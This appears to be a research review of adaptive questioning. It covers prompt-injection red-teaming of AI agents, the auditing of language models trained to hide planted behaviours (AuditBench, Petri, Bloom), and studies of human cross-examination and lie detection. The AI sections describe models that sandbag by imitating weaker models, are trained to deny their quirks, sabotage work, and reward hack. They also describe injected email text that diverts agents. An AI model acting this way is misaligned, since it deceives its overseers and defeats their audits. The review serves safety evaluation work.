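Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, separate the effect of adapting an attack from that of repeating it. They tested whether text planted in workplace services, such as email, could divert an agent from its user's task. In 96 scenarios, a single attempt succeeded 55.2% of the time. Replaying the same text up to three times raised this to 68.8%, and rewriting it after each failure raised it to 77.1%. Repetition therefore added 13.6 points and rewriting another 8.3, but the benefit of rewriting is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from −4 to +21. The study also did not try three different texts written in advance, so any benefit may come from variety rather than feedback.

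Adapting has a clearer effect when the tests stay the same and the questioner only chooses which to run again. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) used 824 recorded trials of an airline customer-service agent on 70 scenarios and weighted each failure from 1 to 5 by its likely consequences. With 50 trials, Thompson sampling using information about each scenario reached 86% of the highest possible weighted total, while spreading the trials evenly reached 25%. The advantage shrank as the number of trials grew, and with 700 trials the figures were 99.7% and 81%.

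Most of this gain does not require Thompson sampling. A simpler rule, which usually reran the scenario with the highest product of failure rate and consequence, reached 82% with 50 trials. More importantly, the total counts repeats of the same failure. The study's cost figures imply about 44 failures for Thompson sampling and 22 for the even spread. The even spread's 22 failures were all in different scenarios, because it ran 50 scenarios once each. Thompson sampling's 44 include repeats, so it may have found fewer scenarios that could fail.

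Evidence on defences is harder to interpret when results are selected for the highest failure rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against prompt injection. For each defence, it reported the highest failure rate under any fixed test and the highest under any adaptive test. On one small model, these rates averaged 21.7% across defences for fixed tests and 41.8% for adaptive tests. Some defences with low failure rates on the fixed tests failed up to 50% of the time on the adaptive ones.

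But the fixed-test rate came from 420 cases, and the adaptive rate from 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable. Suppose a defence fails 84 of the 420 fixed cases, or 20%, and 16 of those failures are among the 40. The same fixed tests would then give a rate of 40% on the smaller set. The highest of several rates is also more likely to be high by chance when the samples are small. Selection alone could not, however, produce a 50% failure rate on the 40 cases for a defence that failed fewer than 20 of the 420 fixed cases, or 4.8%. Running the fixed tests on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap is due to adapting.

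In conversations, most failures may come from the first question. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with three leading models from earlier in the year. Three failed in the first round, and only one of the other 12 failed later, after the questioning program changed its approach. This is weak evidence against following up, because the sample is tiny and the program, trained only on single questions, was not very good at it. It refused three times to write a test, and in longer trial runs it drifted from its aim and began to copy the other model's polite tone.

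### What a discovered failure rate means

Suppose a model's use falls into 20 equally common categories. The model fails 20% of the time in one category and never in the others, so its true failure rate is 1%. A questioner can run 200 tests and has a judge that makes no mistakes.

If the questioner spreads the tests evenly, each category gets ten. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89, and the expected number of failures is two, which matches the true rate of 1%.

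Now suppose the questioner spreads only 100 tests evenly and saves the other 100 for any category that has failed. The faulty category gets five tests at first, and the chance of finding the fault falls to 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. If the questioner finds it, the next 100 tests produce about 20 more failures. The discovered failure rate across all 200 tests is then nearly 11%, around eleven times the true rate, even though every failure is genuine.

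The extra tests are useful because they reduce the error in the estimated failure rate within the faulty category from about 13 percentage points with ten tests to about 4, and they give the developer many more examples to study.

The questioner could also spread the second 100 tests evenly if the first 100 find nothing. This restores the 89% chance of finding the fault. It works less well with two faulty categories, because the questioner may find one and then spend all the remaining tests on it. If two categories each fail 20% of the time, the chance of finding both is 80% when all 200 tests are spread evenly, but only 50% with this plan.

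An overall failure rate can also hide large differences between scenarios. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of adaptive attacks on agents, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 8.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 11.1%. But in one of the 21 scenarios, Opus failed 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. A developer choosing between the two for a particular job would learn more from the results for similar scenarios than from the overall rates.

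### When the judge is wrong

A judge model's errors can outnumber the real failures when failures are rare. Let *r* be the true failure rate, *t* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. As Chouldechova and colleagues explain, the expected measured rate is

*tr* + *f*(1 − *r*).

In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts. The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe replies (*t* ≈ 98%) but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (*f* ≈ 14%). In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added harmless material on the same subject. If the true failure rate were 1%, these error rates would produce a measured rate of about 14.5%, and more than nine in ten reported failures would be false.

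A judge can also miss more failures than it falsely reports. A similar check of 270 verdicts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found 26 missed failures and only 10 false alarms. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a judge always overstates failures, or to apply an error rate from another study.

Judges may be especially unreliable on red-team tests, because these can produce strange replies unlike those developers used to check the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels in such tests and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance on average and tended to count too many attacks as successful. This result is much worse than those of the two hand checks above, probably because accuracy depends so much on the kind of test.

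A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make the comparison between them unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more failures on the other, the measured failure rates could be 60% and 46%.

Adaptive search can make these errors worse because it runs more tests wherever the judge has reported a failure. Suppose none of the 20 categories has a real fault, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of the replies in one of them. After five tests in that category, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%. If that happens and the questioner runs another 100 tests there, the final report will contain about 11 false alarms.

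### Planning a search

The questioner should first decide how rare a fault they want to catch, and set aside enough tests to look for it in every category. A 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 20% of the time takes 14 tests per category, or 280 for 20 categories. The same chance of seeing a fault that occurs 5% of the time takes 59 per category. The remaining tests can be used to follow up on failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario that received few trials because it had not failed should be considered unexamined, not safe.

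Any failure the search finds needs to be confirmed on fresh samples. CART's Judge rates how repeatable a failure seems, but from a single reply, and the seven steps do not include running the test again. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how often a failure recurs in independent trials. One possible rule is to run a test 20 more times and accept the finding if at least two of the new replies fail. This rule would have a 93% chance of confirming a fault that occurs in 20% of replies. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random, a false alarm would pass only 1.7% of the time. The questioner should also try new wordings of the test to see whether the fault extends beyond one prompt.

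Repetition does not remove a judge's systematic errors, so people have to read some of the replies. They should take a random sample of the passes as well as the failures, because otherwise nobody will see what the judge missed. Ideally, they read the replies without knowing the judge's verdicts. If the sample is large enough to estimate *t* and *f*, the questioner can correct a measured rate *m* by calculating (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). The estimates of *t* and *f* have to come from the same model and the same kind of test as *m*.

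Estimating how often failures occur in use requires a separate, fixed sample of prompts. The questioner should draw it at random from realistic use before looking at the search results, and the developer should keep it out of the model's training data. With 1,000 prompts and a true failure rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. If 300 prompts produce no failures, the true rate is probably below about 1%. A random sample may well miss a rare but serious fault that an adaptive search would find, so a developer needs both methods and should report their failure rates separately.

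## Questioning a model to uncover a behaviour it conceals

A red-team search can stop once it has produced an unsafe reply. A questioner trying to uncover a hidden behaviour also has to infer the tendency behind the replies, and cannot rely on the model's own account. Developers now give part of this work to investigator agents, language models that question another model over many turns to find out how it behaves.

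### How an investigator agent works

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a simple agent of this kind, built on the model Claude Haiku 4.5. It follows the usual loop of sending messages to test its guesses about the target model and revising those guesses after each reply. It can continue a conversation, start a new one, or add to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. According to their summary of the project, the agent also keeps a log of its observations and a list of candidate behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it reduces the list to at most ten guesses.

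One target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and treated everyone else normally. An agent limited to ordinary conversation rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. Another version of the agent had a tool that made the target write the user's side of a conversation. Some of the users the target invented said they were from Anthropic, so the agent tried posing as staff of different AI companies and found the favouritism. This version succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

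### Why researchers plant the behaviour

An investigation of an ordinary model is hard to grade because nobody has a full list of what the model might be hiding. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model and test whether an investigator who hasn't been told about it can find it.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word. Another answered questions as if it knew the user's gender, but denied knowing it when asked. The researchers first checked that each model really used its secret, for instance by asking the first one to give hints about a word of its choice. Without such a check, an investigator could lose marks for missing a behaviour that the model had never learned.

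AuditBench has 56 target models, made by training each of 14 behaviours into the open model Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appear only in certain contexts. Half of the targets learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing it.

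Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. An automated questioner extracted confessions, and another model rewrote them to reveal nothing. The milder form of training taught the target to imitate the rewritten replies, and the stronger form also taught it to avoid the original confessions. In the first release of the models, the stronger training cut confessions from about 9% of test prompts to 1% for targets that had learned from conversations, and from 51% to 2% for those that had learned from documents.

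In that release, an average of 11% of the examples in the data for the stronger training wrongly ended with a user's message instead of the model's reply, and some targets began inventing users' replies. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rates below come from the corrected version, so they differ slightly from those first published.

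### Petri and Bloom

Petri is an open-source program that tests AI models for worrying behaviour across many invented situations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 with a trial of 111 scenarios on 14 models, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the program independent of any AI developer.

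The researcher writes seed instructions that briefly describe the situation to test. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target model tries to use. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the final transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the program now comes with more than 170 seeds, allows 30 turns by default, and can score 38 aspects of the target's conduct.

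Because the target doesn't remember the abandoned messages, the auditor can try several follow-ups from the same point without one affecting the next. But the final transcript may then show only the most successful attempt, so it is weak evidence of how often the target would misbehave in ordinary use.

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion program for measuring a behaviour the researcher has already named. One model studies the description of the behaviour, a second writes many scenarios, a third conducts the conversations, and a judge scores them. The questioner still adapts within each conversation but cannot roll the conversation back. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. A researcher might use Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to see how widely it appears across scenarios and models.

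Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten planted quirks. For each quirk, they compared a model instructed to show it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. Without that comparison, the instructed model's high self-promotion score would have looked like a successful detection of the planted quirk.

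The choice of questioner also made a large difference. For a quirk in which the model becomes increasingly peppy, the instructed and ordinary models differed by only one point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 asked the questions, compared with about six points when the other questioners did.

### What AuditBench found

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent 13 different sets of tools and ran it 16 times on each target with each set, for a total of 896 runs per set. A run succeeded if a judge model classified any of the ten guesses as capturing the planted behaviour.

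Three of the tools take the target out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to conceal the behaviour. Prefilling supplies the first words of its reply, user sampling makes it write the user's messages, and text completion gives it plain text to continue. In the basic versions, the agent writes each prompt itself. In the batch versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the agent receives all the replies.

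| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, basic | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, batch | 51.6% |
| User sampling, batch | 53.2% |
| Text completion, batch | 58.0% |

The type of target mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on targets that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% on targets that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these harder targets, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

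The 58.0% for batch text completion is an average of similarly uneven results. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two types of target that had learned from documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the other two. Text completion probably suits a model that learned its behaviour by reading documents about it, so the tool might do much worse on a hidden behaviour that arose in some other way.

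The scoring is also generous because every target has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses carry no penalty, so a run can succeed despite nine wrong guesses. An agent that always guessed "flatters the user" and "agrees with users who are wrong" would be right about two of the 14 behaviours, or 14% of the targets, without asking any questions. AuditBench therefore measures how often an investigator finds a planted behaviour, but not how often it reports one that isn't there.

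### Why the agent missed behaviours

The agent never tried the basic text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's responses, it often supplied words that the target would probably have said anyway. The batch tools helped partly because they did this work for the agent.

Some tools led agents to pursue false leads. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Petri's default seeds mostly concern sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours. The summaries helped with some targets and hurt with others. Agents that had them identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary conversation, but identified a concern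 for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60.

Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem. This tool alters the target's internal activity to make its answers more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating those.

In other cases, the agent saw good evidence and misread it. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that lists the concepts active inside a model listed the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With another target, the Petri summaries directly described its growing enthusiasm, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

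The same concept-listing tool was much more useful with a target that was sceptical of AI regulation. On one version of the target, ordinary conversation had revealed the scepticism in only one of 16 runs. When the tool listed concepts such as AI governance, the agent began asking about AI policy and uncovered the scepticism in eight runs. Once the agent had a subject to ask about, ordinary questions were often enough.

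### Whether breadth matters more than persistence

These failures suggest that varied probing and a good hypothesis may matter more than pursuing one line of questioning at length. Anthropic's earlier *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) also suggests this. It tested an investigator agent on a model with a hidden goal. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

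Some of that gain probably comes from having more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 43%. Pooling still has to pick out the right answer, but the result does not show that the agents learned much from one another. Anthropic also developed its agents on this test, so both figures may be higher than they would be on a new one.

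Later work with stronger models also suggests that the starting hypothesis matters. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as Petri auditors to measure how much misbehaviour the auditors could provoke in coding agents, which is a different task from identifying an unknown behaviour. In one experiment, the auditor could read transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. This raised the scores for reward hacking (here, using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks) in all four pairings of auditor and target, and in one pairing the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10.

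But most of the increase remained when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract, which described the kind of situation that produces reward hacking. The target's past answers added only a little. The transcripts had no consistent effect on sycophancy, on compliance with harmful instructions, or on reward hacking when the researchers framed it differently. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the reward hacking scores in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. A low score from one Petri set-up is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe.

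Neither study isolates the value of adapting questions to earlier answers. All the agents in AuditBench could do this, including those limited to ordinary conversation. The batch tools also changed the number of questions. The 25,000-token limit covered the agent's own writing but not the tools' output, so an agent could receive 100 replies from one short request. This extra evidence may explain some of the batch tools' advantage.

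As with tests of ability, a direct test would compare adaptive and fixed questioning using the same target, the same number of replies and the same model to make the final guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues did have a model guess from the replies to fixed prompts, but they did this to improve the tools and did not match the number of replies to the number the agent saw.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model and another investigates it without knowing how it was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Anthropic later tested its investigator on the same model. Searching the training data and looking inside the model were key to the agents' success, so the human teams' result is not good evidence that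 questioning alone is enough.

Another game went badly for the investigators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Two of the five models performed poorly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not hide their abilities, but the opposing team had given them harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to confuse the investigators.

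The investigators had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. Calling every model honest would have been right for three of the five.

Questioning failed largely because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. They answered nearly everything as a weak model would, so follow-up questions could hardly tell the two apart. To do so, the investigators would have had to stumble on the password. In a practice game where the opposing team had made little effort to fool the investigators, questioning mostly worked but missed one sandbagger.

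The investigators then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Improvement therefore did not prove sandbagging, and the team's score rose only to two out of five. The game had too few models and only one team to give a reliable detection rate, but it shows how a model can defeat a long and careful investigation.

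Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried changing the model so that it would describe its own behaviour. They trained a small add-on using hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to new models and asked those models general questions about themselves. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool in the same comparison. On the sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' game, 33% of replies described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of replies from similar models with other planted behaviours. Such replies are useful as a warning sign, but too unreliable to establish that a particular model is sandbagging.

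Investigators do better when the model isn't trying to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but didn't train them to avoid detection by auditors. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran Petri on all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor who reviewed the results classified all five correctly within two hours.

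Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had almost always flagged the other two's sabotage in individual transcripts, but the program lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. The harmless versions also behaved erratically at times, which made the averages harder to tell apart. The human auditor solved the problem by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Averages can be useful for comparing models, but a few clear cases of sabotage matter even when the average is low.

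### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The most serious objection to all these tests is that behaviours deliberately trained into a model may be unlike those that arise by accident, and could be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways researchers can often recognize, whereas an accidental behaviour may be more diffuse.

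Deliberately planted behaviours could also be harder to find than accidental ones, because few accidental behaviours come with training against confession, and no opposing team has designed them to fool an investigator. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that chose to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, which their models had no need to do. But such a model might adapt its resistance to the investigator's methods.

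Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They first planted five behaviours that appeared only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the replies. They then tried ten indirect ways of drawing out each behaviour, such as prefilling, with 100 replies per method. These methods drew out the behaviours no more often from models that had them than from models that didn't.

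The researchers also examined two behaviours that nobody had planted. The open model Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it couldn't have. Another team had earlier found the false claims about code through a large automated search for prompts, but the researchers' own smaller set of test prompts didn't produce any. Natural behaviours can therefore be as hard to reach by ordinary questioning as planted ones.

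Kane and colleagues' method is to train the model briefly on examples that openly show the suspected behaviour, while letting only a small share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should learn to show it more readily. With 5% of these parameters trained, Qwen's false claims about running code reached 64% of their level after unrestricted training. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found in this model. The method separated the planted behaviours in a similar way, which is some evidence that planted and unplanted behaviours are alike.

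With this method, the investigator doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but somebody still has to suspect that the behaviour exists. AuditBench's agent often failed at that step. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is uncertain.

The difference between planted and natural behaviours affects how reassuring a clean report is. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the investigator never raises a false alarm. If it finds 58% of hidden behaviours, a clean report lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds only 22%, the chance is still about 8%. Until researchers know which planted models are most like real ones, they cannot say which figure is closer to the truth.

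## What experiments on questioning people have found

Experiments support cross-examination as a way to discover the truth much less strongly than legal authorities have. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The US Supreme Court cited his view in *Watkins v. Sowders*, when it held that cross-examination was enough to test the reliability of an eyewitness's identification.

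### Cross-examining honest witnesses

Cross-examiners have aims besides finding the truth. According to *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, they want to discredit unhelpful evidence and get the witness to agree with helpful facts. They therefore rely on leading questions, which suggest the desired answer, and avoid open questions, because a free answer could damage their case.

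The review describes an experiment that Zajac and Hayne published in 2003. They took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children to describe the visit and then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of their interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. The interviewer might tell a child who had mentioned trying on handcuffs that this never happened and that somebody must have told them to say it.

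Under this pressure, 85% of the children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all four. They were just as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Their accuracy ended up no better than chance, even among children who had started with every answer right.

Zajac and Hayne (2006) repeated the experiment with nine- and ten-year-olds in *The negative effect of cross-examination style questioning on children's accuracy*. These children coped better and changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but they still changed 43% of their right answers. At that rate, a challenge lowers accuracy whenever more than about 70% of the first answers are right, even if the children correct every mistake.

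The children mostly still remembered what happened and had apparently been going along with the interviewer. In a later experiment, someone who had gone on the trip with them asked the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. In another experiment, merely repeating the original questions also lowered accuracy, but cross-examination lowered it several times as much.

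In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) tested 22 students who had watched a video of a staged theft. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister questioned them and tried to change their accounts on four points. Sixteen students (73%) changed at least one answer, though nobody changed all four. They changed right answers as well as wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by 26%. But all 22 faced the barrister, so the experiment cannot show how much their accuracy would have fallen in four weeks anyway.

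An online experiment with a comparison group suggests that repeated questioning and the passage of time may explain much of such a fall in accuracy. After watching a crime told in pictures, 151 adults answered 20 plain yes-or-no questions. Three to five days later, they answered questions about the same details, mostly in courtroom style. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. Because they had started with many more right answers than wrong ones, their accuracy fell from 77% to about 65%. But accuracy also fell from 73% to 65% among 30 people who got only plain questions both times.

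In that experiment, negatives and double negatives lowered accuracy, while leading questions did little harm. People who added an explanation to their yes or no were more accurate, especially when the question contained a negative, so some people had probably remembered the detail but misunderstood the question. Nobody argued with them in person, however, so this was a much milder test than courtroom questioning.

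Most of these experiments are better evidence about pressure than about adaptive questioning. The children's interviewers followed a script, whereas a real lawyer chooses the next question based on the last answer. The review by Zajac and colleagues describes one small exception, in which experienced trial lawyers questioned 12 young children without a script. Earlier interviewers had deliberately given the children false information. In many cases, children who had come to believe it gave accurate answers under cross-examination, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

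### Challenging liars

Challenging witnesses can make honest ones change their answers, but it could still help to detect lies if liars changed theirs much more. *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016) tested this with children aged 6 to 11 who had played computer games with a parent. Some parents coached their child to claim falsely that two activities had taken place. For the other children, the activities were real. The researchers then challenged the 56 children who said that both activities had happened. The liars became more accurate and the truthful children became correspondingly less accurate, so their responses did not reveal which children were lying. Neutral questions did not distinguish the two groups either, because both tended to repeat what they had said.

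*The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* (Fogliati and Bussey, 2015) found a similar pattern in 149 children aged about six or nine. Cross-examination led more of the lying children to tell the truth than repeating the original questions did. But it also led uncoached children to withdraw true allegations.

A lawyer who already knows that a child is lying could therefore use a challenge to bring out the truth. Otherwise, the lawyer learns little from a changed answer, because truthful children change their answers too. Watching the exchange may not help much either. In another experiment, adults judging whether children were telling the truth were right 49% of the time after direct questioning and 52% after cross-examination.

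### Holding back the evidence

Choosing their own questions does not in itself make people good at catching lies. In one experiment, 30 criminal investigators with an average of nearly 22 years in the police each questioned a student who either had or had not taken part in a mock drug deal, and could ask whatever they liked. They judged 57% of the students correctly, which was not reliably better than chance, and did exactly as well when they watched a colleague's interview on video.

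The strategic use of evidence technique gives the interviewer a clearer reason for each question. Sandham (2020), in *Improving professional observers veracity judgments*, describes its two premises: liars and truth-tellers think differently, and both try to convince the interviewer that they are honest. Innocent people usually tell the story as it happened, while guilty people tend to leave out or deny incriminating facts unless they know the interviewer can prove them.

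Suppose a witness saw the suspect's car near a burgled shop. The interview would go as follows:

1. Beforehand, the interviewer plans questions that bear on the sighting without revealing it.
2. The interviewer asks for a full account in the suspect's own words.
3. The interviewer asks whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, whether they used it that day and where they went.
4. Only then does the interviewer disclose the sighting and ask about any contradiction.

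If the interviewer mentioned the sighting at the start, a guilty suspect could work an innocent reason for being there into the story.

The technique's developers first tested the timing of disclosure. They sent 64 students to a shop, where some stole money from a briefcase and others had an innocent reason to touch it, so the evidence, which included fingerprints, incriminated both groups. People who watched the interviews judged 42% of the students correctly when the interviewer disclosed the evidence at the start, and 61% when the interviewer held it back until the end. Even with late disclosure, they mistook 46% of the truthful students for liars.

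The technique's developers then spent about three hours teaching it in full to half of a group of 82 police trainees. Each of the 82 trainees questioned one student after a similar mock crime.

| Interviewers | Liars identified | Truth-tellers taken for liars | Correct overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 11 of 20 (55%) | 9 of 21 (43%) | 56% |
| Trained | 18 of 21 (86%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 85% |

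This improvement is large, but its size is uncertain. With 41 trainees in each group, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 11 to 48 percentage points. The trained interviewers also knew to look for contradictions with the evidence, so the result reflects both better questions and better judgement of the answers.

Later research supports the mechanism more firmly than the 85% figure. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often than innocent ones do, and that they do so more when the interviewer discloses it late or gradually rather than early. But small studies seem to have exaggerated some of these effects. The interviewer also still has to decide whether each contradiction is a lie or a mistake.

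The mock suspects were students with little to lose. A real suspect may refuse to answer, or may already know what evidence the police have. Sukumar reports in *Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* that lawyers and legal researchers see these tactics as a threat to the right to a fair trial, partly because a lawyer cannot advise a suspect properly without knowing the evidence. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police, recommends training officers to adapt the timing of disclosure to the interview, because real interviews are less predictable than laboratory ones.

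### Asking what a liar has not prepared

Liars often rehearse answers to the questions they expect, so an interviewer can ask about something that a truthful person will know but a liar probably hasn't thought about. If a traveller claims to be going to a conference, for example, the interviewer might ask how they chose their hotel. A real delegate can usually remember, while a liar has to invent an answer that fits the rest of the story.

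The evidence for teaching this method is weaker than one might expect. In one study, researchers trained police investigators to ask people how they had planned what they said they would do. The investigators followed the training and judged 65% of people correctly, compared with 55% for untrained colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other methods try to make lying more mentally demanding, such as by asking people to tell their story in reverse order. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* reports no benefit from this when people lie about their plans. It also notes doubts about whether the better-than-chance results for mentally demanding interviews are as solid as they first appeared.

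Reviewers disagree about how far research on such methods has come. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* cites meta-analyses in which three methods, including strategic use of evidence, produced useful differences between what liars and truth-tellers said. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* gives a more cautious assessment of a related method that combines memory exercises with yes-or-no questions. In one study, eight hours of training raised experienced US police officers' accuracy in judging recorded statements from barely above chance to around 90%. But much of the evidence for that method comes from a single laboratory, and the review describes it as far from ready for field use.

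*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) tested questioning under more realistic conditions, in a randomized, double-blind trial at international airports where planted passengers lied to security staff. Some agents looked for supposed signs of deception, such as agitation and sweating. Others used Controlled Cognitive Engagement, a method in which agents talk to passengers and test whether their accounts are true. Agents using this method detected 66% of the deceptive passengers, while those looking for suspicious behaviour detected less than 5%.

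Unlike in most laboratory studies, the liars were rare and the agents were doing their normal job. But the wide gap between the two methods partly reflects how badly the older one performed. The trial also compared two complete procedures, so it does not show how much of the gain came from choosing questions based on earlier answers. The planted passengers had far less to lose than a real attacker would. Ormerod and Dando market their method through a company, which makes independent replication especially valuable.

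When liars are rare, the false-alarm rate matters at least as much as the detection rate. Suppose one passenger in 1,000 is deceptive, and agents catch 66% of deceptive passengers but also wrongly suspect 3% of honest ones. They would raise about 45 false alarms for each deceptive passenger they caught.

### Whether fuller answers are more useful

Follow-up questions can also help a willing subject say more. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) built a program that interviews people about how AI is changing their work. Every few turns, it simulates several ways the conversation could continue. It favours the one that seems most likely to cover the planned topics and turn up relevant new ones without asking too many questions.

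With simulated interviewees, the program covered 4.7% more of the planned topics than the best earlier program, and took fewer turns. In a trial with 70 people from seven professions, participants and peers in their professions rated its interviews better and more adaptive than a comparison program's. The peers also confirmed insights about their professions that the comparison program had missed. Earlier programs could also follow up on answers, so these results are stronger evidence that planning follow-ups better helps than that adaptive questioning beats fixed questioning.

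Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, compared adaptive and fixed follow-ups more directly. They had a language model interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten main questions about topics such as values and ways of coping, followed by three to five follow-up questions about answers that were unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic of the person. The participants then said what they would do in 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices from the interviews.

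Of these participants, 26 also answered four fixed follow-up questions, which were the same for everyone. GPT-5's accuracy for these people was 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.028 to +0.042, so neither type was reliably better.

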